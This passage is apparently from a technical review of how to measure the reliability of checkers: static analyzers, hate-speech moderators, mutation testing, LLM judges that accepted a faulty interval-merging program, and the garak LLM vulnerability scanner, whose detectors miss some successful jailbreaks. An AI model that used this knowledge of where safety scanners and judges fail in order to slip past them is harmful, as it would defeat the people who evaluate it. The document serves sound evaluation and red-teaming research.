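A rewrite can preserve what a program does but change whether a rule should fire. SpotBugs warns about `if` statements whose two branches are identical. Statfier sometimes created such a statement when it wrapped code in an `if`, so the new warning was correct. The total of 79 excludes 14 wrong alerts that Statfier produced.

Whether a rewrite is safe depends on the rule. Renaming a variable cannot make an MD5 password secure, but it can create or remove a violation of a naming convention. Zhang and colleagues left out renaming partly because CheckStyle checks style.

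Later studies used rewrites designed for particular language features. In *Understanding and Detecting Annotation-Induced Faults of Static Analyzers*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2024) looked at annotations, the markers that programmers attach to code to give tools extra information. They again started from official test suites and found 43 new faults, 20 of which developers have fixed. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) reports that 11 of 17 rewrites for Rust exposed at least one fault.

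### Seeds written by a model

Statfier needs existing examples. *StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write the seed examples from the rules' descriptions. The model also writes a test that should trigger the bug and judges whether the resulting failure matches the description. It then produces variants of the seed using nine kinds of rewrite, such as renaming a variable, duplicating an assignment or adding a branch that never runs. StaAgent keeps a variant if it behaves like the seed on the same tests, then runs the analyzer on both.

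One SpotBugs rule concerns Java's `hashCode`, which turns an object into a 32-bit whole number. Programmers sometimes take the absolute value to get rid of a minus sign:

```java
int h = input.hashCode();
return Math.abs(h);
```

`Math.abs` works for every signed 32-bit integer except the lowest, −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart is one more than the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647, so `Math.abs` returns the same negative number. A program that uses the result as a position in a list could crash. The model's test used the word "polygenelubricants", whose hash is the lowest integer.

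SpotBugs flagged the seed. The model then added a `switch` statement that always falls to its default case and leaves the result unchanged, and SpotBugs no longer reported the bug. SpotBugs probably fails to trace where the number came from when the code branches. Across all the analyzers, rewrites that added branches or loops generally exposed more faults than renaming did.

Nnorom and colleagues ran StaAgent with five models on 700 rules from SpotBugs, SonarQube, ErrorProne, Infer and PMD. They found 64 faulty rules or parts of rules. In 43 cases, the analyzer caught the seed but missed at least one variant. In the other 21, it missed both the seed and a variant.

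These 21 cases are a different kind of evidence because the analyzer gave the same answer both times. We learn nothing by comparing the answers, so each case depends entirely on the seed containing the bug. In effect, the model has written a new positive example, and someone has to check its label.

Nnorom and colleagues ran Statfier on the current versions of four of the analyzers and found 25 faults, 11 of which StaAgent had also found. They then gave StaAgent the official test programs that Statfier uses for SpotBugs and Infer. StaAgent found 12 faults and Statfier found 14, with none in common. Some difference was expected because the two tools make different rewrites, but an analyzer can evidently pass one set of rewrites and still fail another.

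### Most raw alerts were wrong

Two of the researchers checked StaAgent's alerts by hand. The totals below add up their results for the five analyzers, and a fault counts once for each model that found it:

| Model | Alerts | Real faults | Share real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Codestral | 93 | 31 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 15 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 132 | 17 | 13% |
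| CodeLlama | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| All | 330 | 85 | 26% |

Alerts about a lost variant were right 32% of the time, and alerts about a missed seed only 18%. This is consistent with a missed seed being weaker evidence, since it may be a harmless program that the model labelled as buggy. The best models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, validated seeds with only 79% accuracy.

The rewrites were unreliable too, with about 69% of the variants passing validation. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama sometimes repaired the bug while rewriting the program. When a DeepSeek-Coder repair passed validation, the analyzer correctly reported no bug, but the result looked like a miss. Running the same tests on both programs cannot rule out such repairs, so StaAgent's check on its variants has the same weakness as the self-tests it is meant to improve on.

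Tests also can't trigger every flaw. One ErrorProne rule looks for a thread, a separate strand of execution, that a program creates but never starts. Nothing fails when such a program runs, so a test can't detect the flaw, and StaAgent may discard a good seed.

When the paper appeared, developers had fixed two of the 64 faults and confirmed three, but had not yet replied about the rest. StaAgent's findings therefore have much less independent support than Statfier's. The models are also old now, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

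### Rewrites that should change the answer

A tester can catch a rule that flags everything by removing the flaw from an example and checking that the flag disappears. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) added this check in a tool called LLM4SAST, along with one in which GPT-4o inserts a new flaw.

In one example, a Rust program frees memory and then reads it. GPT-4o repaired the program by keeping the memory allocated for longer. Miri, a tool that checks a Rust program as it runs, found the error in the original program but not in the repaired one. The static analyzer LockBud still reported the error after the repair. LockBud's developers confirmed the fault in their tool within a day and traced it to an update of the Rust tools it depends on.

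LLM4SAST found 66 faults in six analyzers for Java and Rust, and developers had confirmed or fixed at least 32 of them. Rewrites that preserved the program's meaning exposed 31 faults, repairs exposed 19, and inserted flaws exposed 16. Statfier does not make the last two kinds of change, which exposed more than half of the faults. However, they require more trust in the model, which has to repair a program correctly.

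### Hateful and harmless sentences

People have to judge whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning, because text can't be run like a program to see whether its behaviour has changed. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite of 3,728 short English texts for hate-speech detectors. They divided the suite into 29 functions, each covering one kind of statement. Eighteen cover hateful statements, such as threats or slurs, and 11 cover harmless ones. They chose the functions based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate.

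HateCheck uses both kinds of rewrite. Some preserve the hatred, for example by misspelling a word or swapping in another group's name. Others change as little as possible to reverse the label, so "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Other harmless texts negate a hateful statement, quote one to condemn it, or use a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

Five trained annotators labelled each text, and for 99.4% of the texts at least four agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with texts built from the same templates. They had already left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but the suite covers only cases that people find clear.

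HateCheck tested four hate speech detectors around the end of 2020. Two were versions of the language model BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. One BERT model classified 35% of texts correctly when they named women and 69% to 74% when the same sentences named any of the other six groups. Perspective flagged 99% of direct expressions of hatred, but also 96% of negated ones, such as "No [group] deserves to die". It seems to have flagged the hateful words without taking the "no" into account.

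SiftNinja classified 96% of the negated statements correctly, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything, including only 9% of all the hateful texts. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall, as for the pairs of programs in Juliet, gives about 38 percentage points for Perspective and −4 for SiftNinja, slightly worse than random guessing.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on one function shows only that the model lacks that particular weakness. Such tests are still useful alongside ordinary held-out data because they can reveal failures that held-out scores miss. Both BERT models scored about 70 out of 100 on unseen parts of their own datasets (F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes), but they misclassified nearly nine in ten negated statements.

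*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. A rewrite that preserves meaning in one language may therefore have no counterpart in another.

### What newer moderation models still get wrong

The scores from 2020 are now history. Newer language models do much better on negation, but *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found high error rates on other harmless functions in HateCheck. The study gave three general-purpose models various definitions of hate speech and averaged the results, shown here beside Perspective's old ones:

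| Harmless text | Perspective, 2020 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 84% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Refers to hate to condemn it | 82% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 72% | 71% | at most 22% | 48% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 96% | 37% | at most 22% | 22% |

The two limits for Mistral come from its list of worst functions, which ends at 22% and includes neither function. The models were not specially trained as moderators, so a dedicated product could do better, but *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with over five million queries and found similar mistakes. The services wrongly flagged condemnations of hate and reclaimed slurs, often reacted to group names such as "black", and missed hatred that named no group.

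An overall score can hide these mistakes. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.92 for language-model moderators on GPT HateCheck, a synthetic successor to the original suite, but worse results on datasets with more nuanced language. Synthetic sentences may be easier to classify than real ones. Any public suite also becomes less useful as a test once developers can train on it, and the original HateCheck has been public for years.

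Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, looked only at slurs, using 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. They tested four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3, and four general models, including GPT-4o. None agreed reliably with the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Some of the disagreement may come from how Chance and Chang interpreted the systems' outputs. For instance, if Llama Guard marked a post as unsafe for any reason, they counted that as labelling the slur derogatory.

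The annotators had labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the group in question. The same words from an outsider could be an insult, so a checker that reads only the post may lack the information it needs, much like a rule that reads only the line `h = hashlib.md5(data)`. Chance and Chang also added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

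## Experiments that plant known faults to test the checker

A test suite is a checker that flags a program when at least one test fails. Its negative examples are correct programs, and its positive examples are programs known to be wrong. Few teams have many known faulty programs, so they deliberately plant faults in correct ones. The same method works for a model acting as judge, which should reject an answer with a planted error. Whoever plants the fault usually knows the right label, but the change sometimes turns out to be harmless.

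### Mutation testing

Software engineers call the automated version of this method mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=` or a deleted statement. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

Suppose that a website accepts only passwords with at least 12 characters:

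```python
def long_enough(password):
    return len(password) >= 12
```

The suite has two tests, which check that the function rejects a 3-character password and accepts a 20-character one. Its author then adds a test with 12 characters and another with 11:

| The mutant returns | Tests with 3 and 20 characters | After adding 12 | After adding 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `True` | killed | killed | killed |
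| `len(password) > 12` | survives | killed | killed |
| `len(password) >= 13` | survives | killed | killed |
| `len(password) >= 11` | survives | survives | killed |

The original tests run every line of the function but kill only one mutant in four. A team that measured only code coverage, the share of lines that tests run, would think the function needed no more tests.

Changing `>= 12` to `> 11` would not affect the function's output, because lengths are whole numbers. No test can kill an equivalent mutant like this one, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing.

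### Why small faults might be enough

Real faults can be much larger than a changed comparison. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that tests that catch simple errors often catch much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. For example, the 12-character test also catches a function that differs from the original in two places and requires more than 15 characters. The coupling effect makes mutation testing practical, because a tool can try every small change to a program but not every combination of changes.

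The method also assumes that the programmer is competent. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) calls this the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that either the program is correct or some program close to it is. Suppose a program *P* passes all its tests, and the tests distinguish *P* from every nearby program that behaves differently. If *P* were wrong, some nearby program *Q* would be correct. *Q* would give the same expected answers as *P* on every test, so the tests would not distinguish them, and *Q* would have to behave exactly like *P*. This contradicts the assumption that *P* is wrong, so *P* must be correct.

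This proof considers only programs close to *P*, so it avoids the problem with patterns A, B and C, which agreed on all four examples but not on other code. The hypothesis is reasonable for an experienced programmer. It seems less safe for a language model, which can misread a request and write a tidy program for a different task, and no small change would make that program correct.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for decision tables, a restricted kind of program. A decision table lists yes-or-no questions about its input and rules that state which actions to take for which answers. If every rule leads to different actions, and a few other conditions hold, tests that catch every change to a single "don't care" entry also catch every other table with the same questions and actions. This saves a lot of work, because ten questions allow 1,024 possible inputs but each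 rule has at most 20 such changes.

They also gave a counterexample with two tables in which several rules lead to the same action. The first table, in effect, acts if the answers to questions 1 and 3 match, and the second acts if the answers to questions 2 and 4 match. Eight tests kill every mutant of the first table that isn't equivalent to it. The two tables agree on all eight tests but disagree on the other eight possible inputs. A programmer who compared the wrong pair of answers could therefore pass a test suite with a perfect mutation score and still be wrong on half of all inputs.

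### Planted faults and real ones

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied how often the coupling effect holds in ordinary software. They collected 1,179 changes that developers of five open-source Java programs had marked as bug fixes, then kept the 357 bugs that a test could reproduce and whose fixes they could separate from unrelated edits.

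For each bug, researchers compared a test suite that missed it with one that caught it, where the two suites differed by exactly one test. If planted faults are a good substitute for real ones, the suite that caught the bug should also detect more planted faults (mutants). It did for 73% of the bugs.

They examined the other 95 by hand. For 25, a stronger version of an existing kind of change would have produced a suitable mutant. One of these bugs came from calling `indexOf`, which finds the first occurrence of a character, instead of `lastIndexOf`. Another 7 needed a new kind of change. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the bugs studied, no obvious kind of small change would have helped.

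The 73% also depends partly on code coverage. A test that runs new code tends to kill mutants simply because it reaches them:

| The test that caught the bug | Comparisons | Killed more mutants | Extra mutants killed, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ran new lines of code | 222 | 94% | 28 |
| Ran no new lines | 258 | 59% | 2 |

The study's 230,000 mutants average roughly 640 per bug, so two extra mutants would hardly change the mutation score. A team could miss an important bug without seeing anything unusual in its score.

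Mutation scores are still useful for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 suites and found that the mutation score predicted whether a suite caught the real bug better than code coverage did. However, developers had already found all 357 bugs in the study and could write tests for them. Bugs that nobody has noticed may be less like mutants.

Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A test suite that catches most hand-planted faults might therefore catch an even larger share of real ones, if they are of the same kinds.

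### Sixteen broken programs

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, planted faults by hand to test the study's held-out test suites. The study is mainly about model judges, so it needed a reliable way to tell which programs were correct. Each of its four small Python tasks had a visible suite, which an automated search could use to improve its programs, and a held-out suite, which alone determined whether a program counted as correct. Any weakness in the held-out suites would have distorted the results.

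Gozel ran 16 deliberately broken programs against the held-out test suites, with faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and mistakes at boundaries. Fifteen failed, and the correct reference programs passed. The runs also showed that only the visible tests covered one task's error handling. Gozel repaired the held-out suite and ran the broken programs again, so the count of 15 may partly reflect the repair.

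The sixteenth program sorted the caller's list in place, which means that it rearranged the original list instead of a copy. One check in the task of merging overlapping intervals should have caught this. A check with the same weakness might look like this:

```python
data = [(1, 2), (4, 6)]
merge(data)
assert data == [(1, 2), (4, 6)]
```

The list is already in order, so sorting it changes nothing and the check passes. If the list had started with `(4, 6)`, the check would have failed.

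A test suite can also be too strict, a fault that some public coding benchmarks share. Running a correct reference program won't reveal an unjustified requirement if the program happens to meet it. Gozel therefore looked for a sentence in the task description to support each held-out check, and found none for two of them. One required the interval function to leave its input list unchanged. The other required a function that reads durations to raise a type error for `None` or raw bytes.

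The sixteenth program may have been wrongly labeled faulty. The task never forbade sorting the list in place, so if the program had no other fault, the suite's pass was arguably correct.

Gozel found the two unjustified checks only after the main experiment and then replayed all 1,642 stored programs to see whether they had affected the results. Neither had changed the number of wrongly accepted programs. But removing the interval check lowered the average held-out score on that task from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run, because every program had passed that check.

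The number of checks in a suite is a poor guide to its quality. Gozel calls a held-out check reachable if some known wrong program fails it but passes all the visible tests. Otherwise, the check has not caught anything that the visible tests would miss. Of the 13 held-out checks, 12 were reachable. The exception was the check for a changed list, which every program passed, whether correct or broken.

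Whether a check counts as reachable depends on which wrong programs someone has tried. A program that sorted the caller's list in descending order would presumably fail the check for a changed list, and might make that check reachable. A reachable check can also be unfair, like the one for `None` and raw bytes.

### A judge that solves the task first

Gozel used the held-out suites to measure how often a model judge accepted wrong programs. The faults in this part of the study arose as the search kept the programs that scored best, and nobody planted them.

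Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs for a task, then used the best two as the starting point for the next eight. Twelve rounds produced 96 programs. Half of each program's score came from the visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge ran in DeepEval, a widely used evaluation package, with the settings its documentation recommends. Gozel counted a program as wrongly accepted if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the held-out suite.

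On the interval task, this happened to 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another. The task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). The winning program contained this condition:

```python
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

Because of the `+ 1`, the program also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge quoted the condition, described what it did and gave the program full marks, saying that (1, 2) and (3, 4) were touching intervals. The extra 1 did not change the result of any visible test.

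Mutation testing is good at exposing small faults like the `+ 1`. If someone had planted it in a correct program before the search began, they would have seen that the visible tests did not catch it.

Gozel then tried commit-first judging, a defence proposed in earlier work. The judge solves the task before it sees any candidate, then compares each candidate with its own solution. None of the 24 relevant default configurations Gozel examined in eight evaluation frameworks works this way.

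| Task | Wrongly accepted by the ordinary judge, of 96 | Wrongly accepted by the commit-first judge, of 96 | The judge's own solution |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | correct |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | wrong |

Commit-first judging removed the problem on the interval task but made it worse on the duration task. The judge's own duration program accepted badly formed input, so a candidate with the same error looked right. Here again, the checker and its reference answer shared a mistake. In one run, the final programs had a held-out score of 0.667, the same as the judge's solution, although the search gave them an average score of 0.99. In the other run, the held-out score recovered to 0.958. Gozel began recording the judge's solutions only after the first runs, so the last column of the table doesn't cover every run.

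Gozel suggests predicting whether commit-first judging will work by asking the judge to solve each task a few times and running the held-out tests on its answers. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the bad result there. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, and commit-first judging worked perfectly on that task. If its true success rate is one in three, two runs would both start from a correct solution only about one time in nine. Gozel may have been lucky, or three attempts may have been too few to estimate the rate.

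A more capable judge was not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts and wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs as an ordinary judge on that task.

The experiment is small. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start, so the judge had no wrong programs to accept. Each figure for Opus 4.8 on the other two comes from a pair of runs, and the result for Haiku comes from one. The rule Gozel had set in advance for which tasks to include also excluded all four. Gozel reported them anyway and called the rule a design error.

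Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that judges are unreliable. But anyone can check the counts, because Gozel published the test suites, the broken programs and a record of every candidate.

### Errors injected into test prompts

Researchers can also plant faults in text. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* refined its model-based checker on 900 faulty cases, then tested it on 3,000 more. The checker caught 2,997 of them, a recall of 99.9%.

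The cases came from an extension of IFEval, a benchmark whose prompts set requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. The checker was GPT-5-mini, and its instructions included the code that verifies each requirement. The 3,000 cases were new, but a model had apparently been told to inject the errors, as with the first 900. The high recall therefore shows that the checker catches new errors of this sort, but errors that people make by accident may be different.

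IFEval contained accidental errors. One prompt asked for at least four "#" characters, but the verifying code could count only letters. Another asked the model to avoid commas and also to repeat a sentence that contained them. The published recall figures are for injected errors, but recall on accidental ones like these would be more informative.

The developers tested for false alarms by running the checker on IFEval's 541 original prompts, and they report a precision of 90.0%. Precision usually means the share of flagged prompts that were flawed. But the developers also conclude that the checker loses few valid prompts, so they may mean that 90% of all the prompts passed. In that case, the checker flagged about 54 prompts, and its false-alarm rate was below 10% because, according to the developers, many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous. Under the usual meaning, calculating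 the specificity would require knowing how many prompts the checker flagged.

### Checkers generated from tests

In *FlyCatcher*, Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026) started with negative examples and planted faults afterwards. FlyCatcher uses a language model to turn an existing test into a runtime checker, which monitors a program as it runs and raises an error if something is wrong. One test for ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers, adds a child to a node, removes it and checks that the node has no children. The checker built from this test keeps its own record of the children added and removed, and compares it with the node's list after each change.

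FlyCatcher runs each new checker alongside tests that the software is known to pass, so the checker should raise no errors. If it does, FlyCatcher gives the error message to the model, which revises the checker, with a limit of 125 attempts. Souza and colleagues applied this method to 400 tests from four large Java systems. Using Claude Sonnet 4, they obtained 334 checkers that passed, compared with 48 when the model received no feedback.

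They then ran all 334 with the systems' full test suites, and 300 still raised no errors. The other 34 had been revised until they passed, but then failed on other tests, so the first pass overstated how well they would generalise.

Souza and colleagues describe the 300 as correct, but all of these runs used software presumed to work. FlyCatcher requires every checker to contain an assertion, a condition that must hold, but an assertion that is always true would also have passed.

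Planted faults can show what a checker misses. Souza and colleagues created 3,366 mutants of ZooKeeper, each with a fault in code that the original tests ran, and those tests detected 1,544. They reran the tests on the other 1,822 with 80 of the checkers switched on and detected 26 more, or 1.4%, so the checkers can detect some faults that the tests miss.

The 1.4% is a poor estimate of recall. Souza and colleagues inspected 30 of the mutants that the checkers missed and found that 18 were equivalent to the original program. In the other 12, the tests never triggered the fault, in one case because it affected only Windows and the experiment ran on Linux. If the 30 are typical, about 700 of the missed mutants contain a real fault, and the checkers caught about 3.5% of the real faults that the tests had missed. This figure still depends on the tests as well as the checkers, because a runtime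 checker can't detect a fault that never affects the run.

The comparison with T2C, an earlier tool, may also overstate FlyCatcher's advantage. FlyCatcher's checkers killed 26 mutants and T2C's killed 5, so Souza and colleagues report that FlyCatcher detected 5.2 times as many. But they tried T2C only on those 26 mutants, so it could not have found any that FlyCatcher missed.

To measure false alarms, Souza and colleagues ran ZooKeeper and the database Cassandra under common workloads with network failures, for five minutes per checker. In Cassandra, none of 37,600 checker calls failed. In ZooKeeper, 169 of about 5.5 million calls failed, and they counted all of these as false alarms. This is only 0.003% of calls, but the 80 ZooKeeper checkers ran for less than seven hours in total, so there were about 25 false alarms an hour. If most came from one or two checkers, a team could switch those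 off. Only 44% of the ZooKeeper checkers and 37% of the Cassandra checkers were called, so the experiment provides no evidence about the false-alarm rate of the rest.

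## Measured error rates on labelled model output

Testing a checker on planted faults shows which ones it can catch, but not how often it is wrong on real output. To measure its error rate, someone has to collect real output, label each item as flawed or acceptable, and count the checker's mistakes.

Garak is a free scanner that sends a language model prompts meant to make it fail, then uses programs called detectors to look for failures in the replies (NVIDIA, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*). Its main result is the attack success rate, the share of replies that a detector flags. If the detector is wrong about many replies, this rate can be badly wrong too.

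Garak's developers wanted a tool to run every detector on positive and negative examples, partly because a classifier might miss some kinds of hate speech. Their current method, described in *Detector Quality Metrics*, goes further by evaluating detectors on benchmark datasets labelled by a mix of people and language models.

### How garak scores its detectors

In Garak, a hit is a reply that contains the failure, and a pass is a reply without it. Garak sorts detectors into five tiers by their F1 score on hits: critical (up to 0.2), poor (up to 0.4), moderate (up to 0.6), good (up to 0.8) and excellent (above 0.8).

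F1 ignores correct silences, so it depends heavily on how many hits the benchmark contains. If a share *p* of the samples are hits, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, which gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A fair coin has a recall of one half and the same precision:

| Hits in the benchmark | F1 if the detector flags everything | F1 of a coin toss |
|---:|---:|---:|
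| 5% | 0.10 (critical) | 0.09 (critical) |
| 50% | 0.67 (good) | 0.50 (moderate) |
| 70% | 0.82 (excellent) | 0.58 (moderate) |

A detector that flags everything can therefore reach the top tier if most of the samples are hits. Its F1 on passes would be zero, and Garak's results file has a field for that too, so both F1 scores are worth reading. The file shown in the documentation is only a template. It lists an F1 of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85% for a placeholder detector, but the listed precision, recall and specificity imply an accuracy of about 83%.

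Garak computes a bootstrap interval to show how much a score might vary with other samples of the same kind. It draws a new set of hits at random from the labelled hits, allowing repeats, does the same with the passes, and calculates F1 for the combined set. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Garak requires at least 50 samples to compute the interval.

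Fifty is a low minimum, and the method understates uncertainty when a detector does well. If a detector makes no errors on 25 hits and 25 passes, every redrawn set also has no errors, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. But by the exact formula behind the rule of three, 25 random passes without errors are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%.

Garak's documentation adds that F1 may not be meaningful for detectors that match one fixed marker. Its example is `dan.DAN`, which searches for "[DAN]", a marker that some replies include when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) has worked. The detector always finds the marker if it is there, so a low F1 doesn't mean the search is broken. The successful jailbreaks it misses show where a better detector is needed.

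This is reasonable advice for the person who maintains the search. But for someone who reads the attack success rate, a low F1 is a reason to doubt that rate, because the search counts a reply as safe if it gives in to the attack without printing the marker. F1 would be uninformative only if the labels came from the marker itself, because any working search would then score 1.0.

### Phrase lists for refusals

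In many tests the model is supposed to refuse, so the detector has to recognise a refusal. Garak's older method, MitigationBypass, uses a list of keywords from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations used to train the Vicuna models. It ignores case and flags any reply that contains none of the keywords. A refusal in other words is therefore a false alarm, and a new model with its own style of refusing can look unsafe. The detector also misses replies that apologise using one of the keywords and then comply.

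Garak now also has a refusal classifier, trained on about 19,900 synthetic samples, which should depend less on exact wording. However, the classifier that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on artificial strings did much worse on real conversations, so Garak's classifier also needs to be tested on real replies.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how garak's default detectors perform on current output. They ran 25 categories of test on three models, including GPT-5-mini, and gave the same replies to the default detectors and to a judge, Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories. For those categories, another model, GPT-5.2, supplied reference labels without seeing either verdict. The default detectors matched these labels 72% of the time on average, and the judge 89%. Some categories were far from the average:

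| What the detector looks for | Default detector | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers to overly complex questions | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Repeated training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers to requests the model should refuse | 74.3% | 97.3% |
| Code for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Average of 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The last two categories account for 45% of the total difference between the detectors and the judge. An accuracy of 2% is far worse than a coin toss. The detector may have flagged almost every reply when almost none was a hit, or flagged almost none when almost every reply was a hit. Publishing recall and specificity for each category would have shown which happened.

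The 72% covers only the 22 categories where the graders disagreed, so it is not an average for all of garak. Even if the default detectors had made no mistakes in the other three categories, their average over all 25 would have been only 76%.

About 82% of garak's built-in detectors follow explicit rules, such as text searches and refusal lists, so the study does not measure the refusal list's error rate separately. The closest figure is probably the one for requests that a model should refuse, where the default detector misclassified about one reply in four. In one of the study's examples, a keyword detector counts a refusal as a successful attack.

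### What one human labeller adds

The reference labels came from a language model, GPT-5.2, and a model judge may share its mistakes. To check the labels, the first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the reply as a hit and the author did not. In some of these 10 replies, the model had decoded only part of a hidden text.

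The default detectors disagreed with GPT-5.2 on about 28% of replies, and GPT-5.2 disagreed with the author on 7%. If the 7% holds for the whole set, the detectors would agree with the author on roughly 65% to 79% of replies and the judge on roughly 82% to 96%, depending on how the errors overlap.

The judge does better even if it shares as many mistakes as possible with GPT-5.2. But the margin is small, because the two ranges would overlap if the 7% were really 9%, which is quite possible with 200 samples. The author also applied the criteria written for the judge, so another person might disagree more often with both the author and the judge.

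Erez and colleagues found that replacing every default detector with the judge would add $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only the few with the most to gain would add 15 cents and raise accuracy from 72% to 82%. The highest accuracy, 89.9%, came from replacing 17 of the 22 detectors. They used the same labels to choose which detectors to replace and to measure the resulting accuracy, so the lead over replacing all 22 (89.3%) may be due to chance. A majority vote of three judges did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

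### How the choice of examples changes the rates

A checker's recall and specificity are averages over easy and hard cases, so they change with the mix of cases, though they are often treated as fixed. Suppose a refusal list recognises 98% of blunt refusals and 50% of polite changes of subject. Its false-alarm rate is 2% on a benchmark with only blunt refusals, but 16% on a real model if 30% of that model's refusals are changes of subject. Semgrep's recall also varied, from 68% on Python to about 10% on JavaScript.

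Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, asked why many tests seemed excellent at first but later proved of little value. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that tests need to be evaluated on a broad range of both sick and healthy people. A test can easily separate patients with advanced disease from healthy volunteers, but doctors need it for early disease and for people who have similar symptoms from another cause.

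Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of the effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared results using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines recall *r* and specificity *s*:

odds ratio = *rs* / ((1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)).

A diagnostic test that does no better than a coin toss has an odds ratio of 1. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high, on average (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5), as studies of the people doctors would normally test.

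A checker with 95% recall and 95% specificity has an odds ratio of 361. Dividing by three gives about 120, which corresponds to roughly 92% for each rate. When 2% of outputs are flawed, this drop of about three percentage points lowers precision from 28% to 18%. The factor need not be exactly three for model output, but a self-test is likely to overstate accuracy when its author collects obvious violations and obviously harmless replies, as most do. A suite of deliberately difficult cases, such as HateCheck, can make a detector look worse than it would on ordinary text.

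Lijmer and colleagues also found that odds ratios were 2.2 times as high when researchers confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Evaluators of checkers do something similar when they inspect flagged outputs carefully and assume the rest are acceptable. Odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when the person making the diagnosis knew the test result, although the confidence interval extended down to 1.0. Hiding the checker's verdict from labellers is still sensible because it takes little effort.

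### Correcting the flagged rate

If a team knows a checker's recall and specificity, it can estimate how many outputs are really flawed. The flagged rate *a* consists of flawed outputs that the checker catches and acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. With *p* for the true rate,

*a* = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*:

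true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Suppose a checker flags 10% of outputs, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated true rate is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, which is below the flagged rate because the false alarms outnumber the misses.

The result depends heavily on specificity. With the flagged rate and recall unchanged, the estimates are:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
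|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0% |
| 93% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 6.7% |
| 97% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 11.4% |

Lowering recall from 80% to 70% would raise the estimate only from 6.7% to 7.7%. A team with limited time should therefore label more acceptable outputs than flawed ones. If the checker correctly passed 95 of 100 random acceptable outputs, the 95% interval for specificity would run from about 89% to 98%, and the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 10%.

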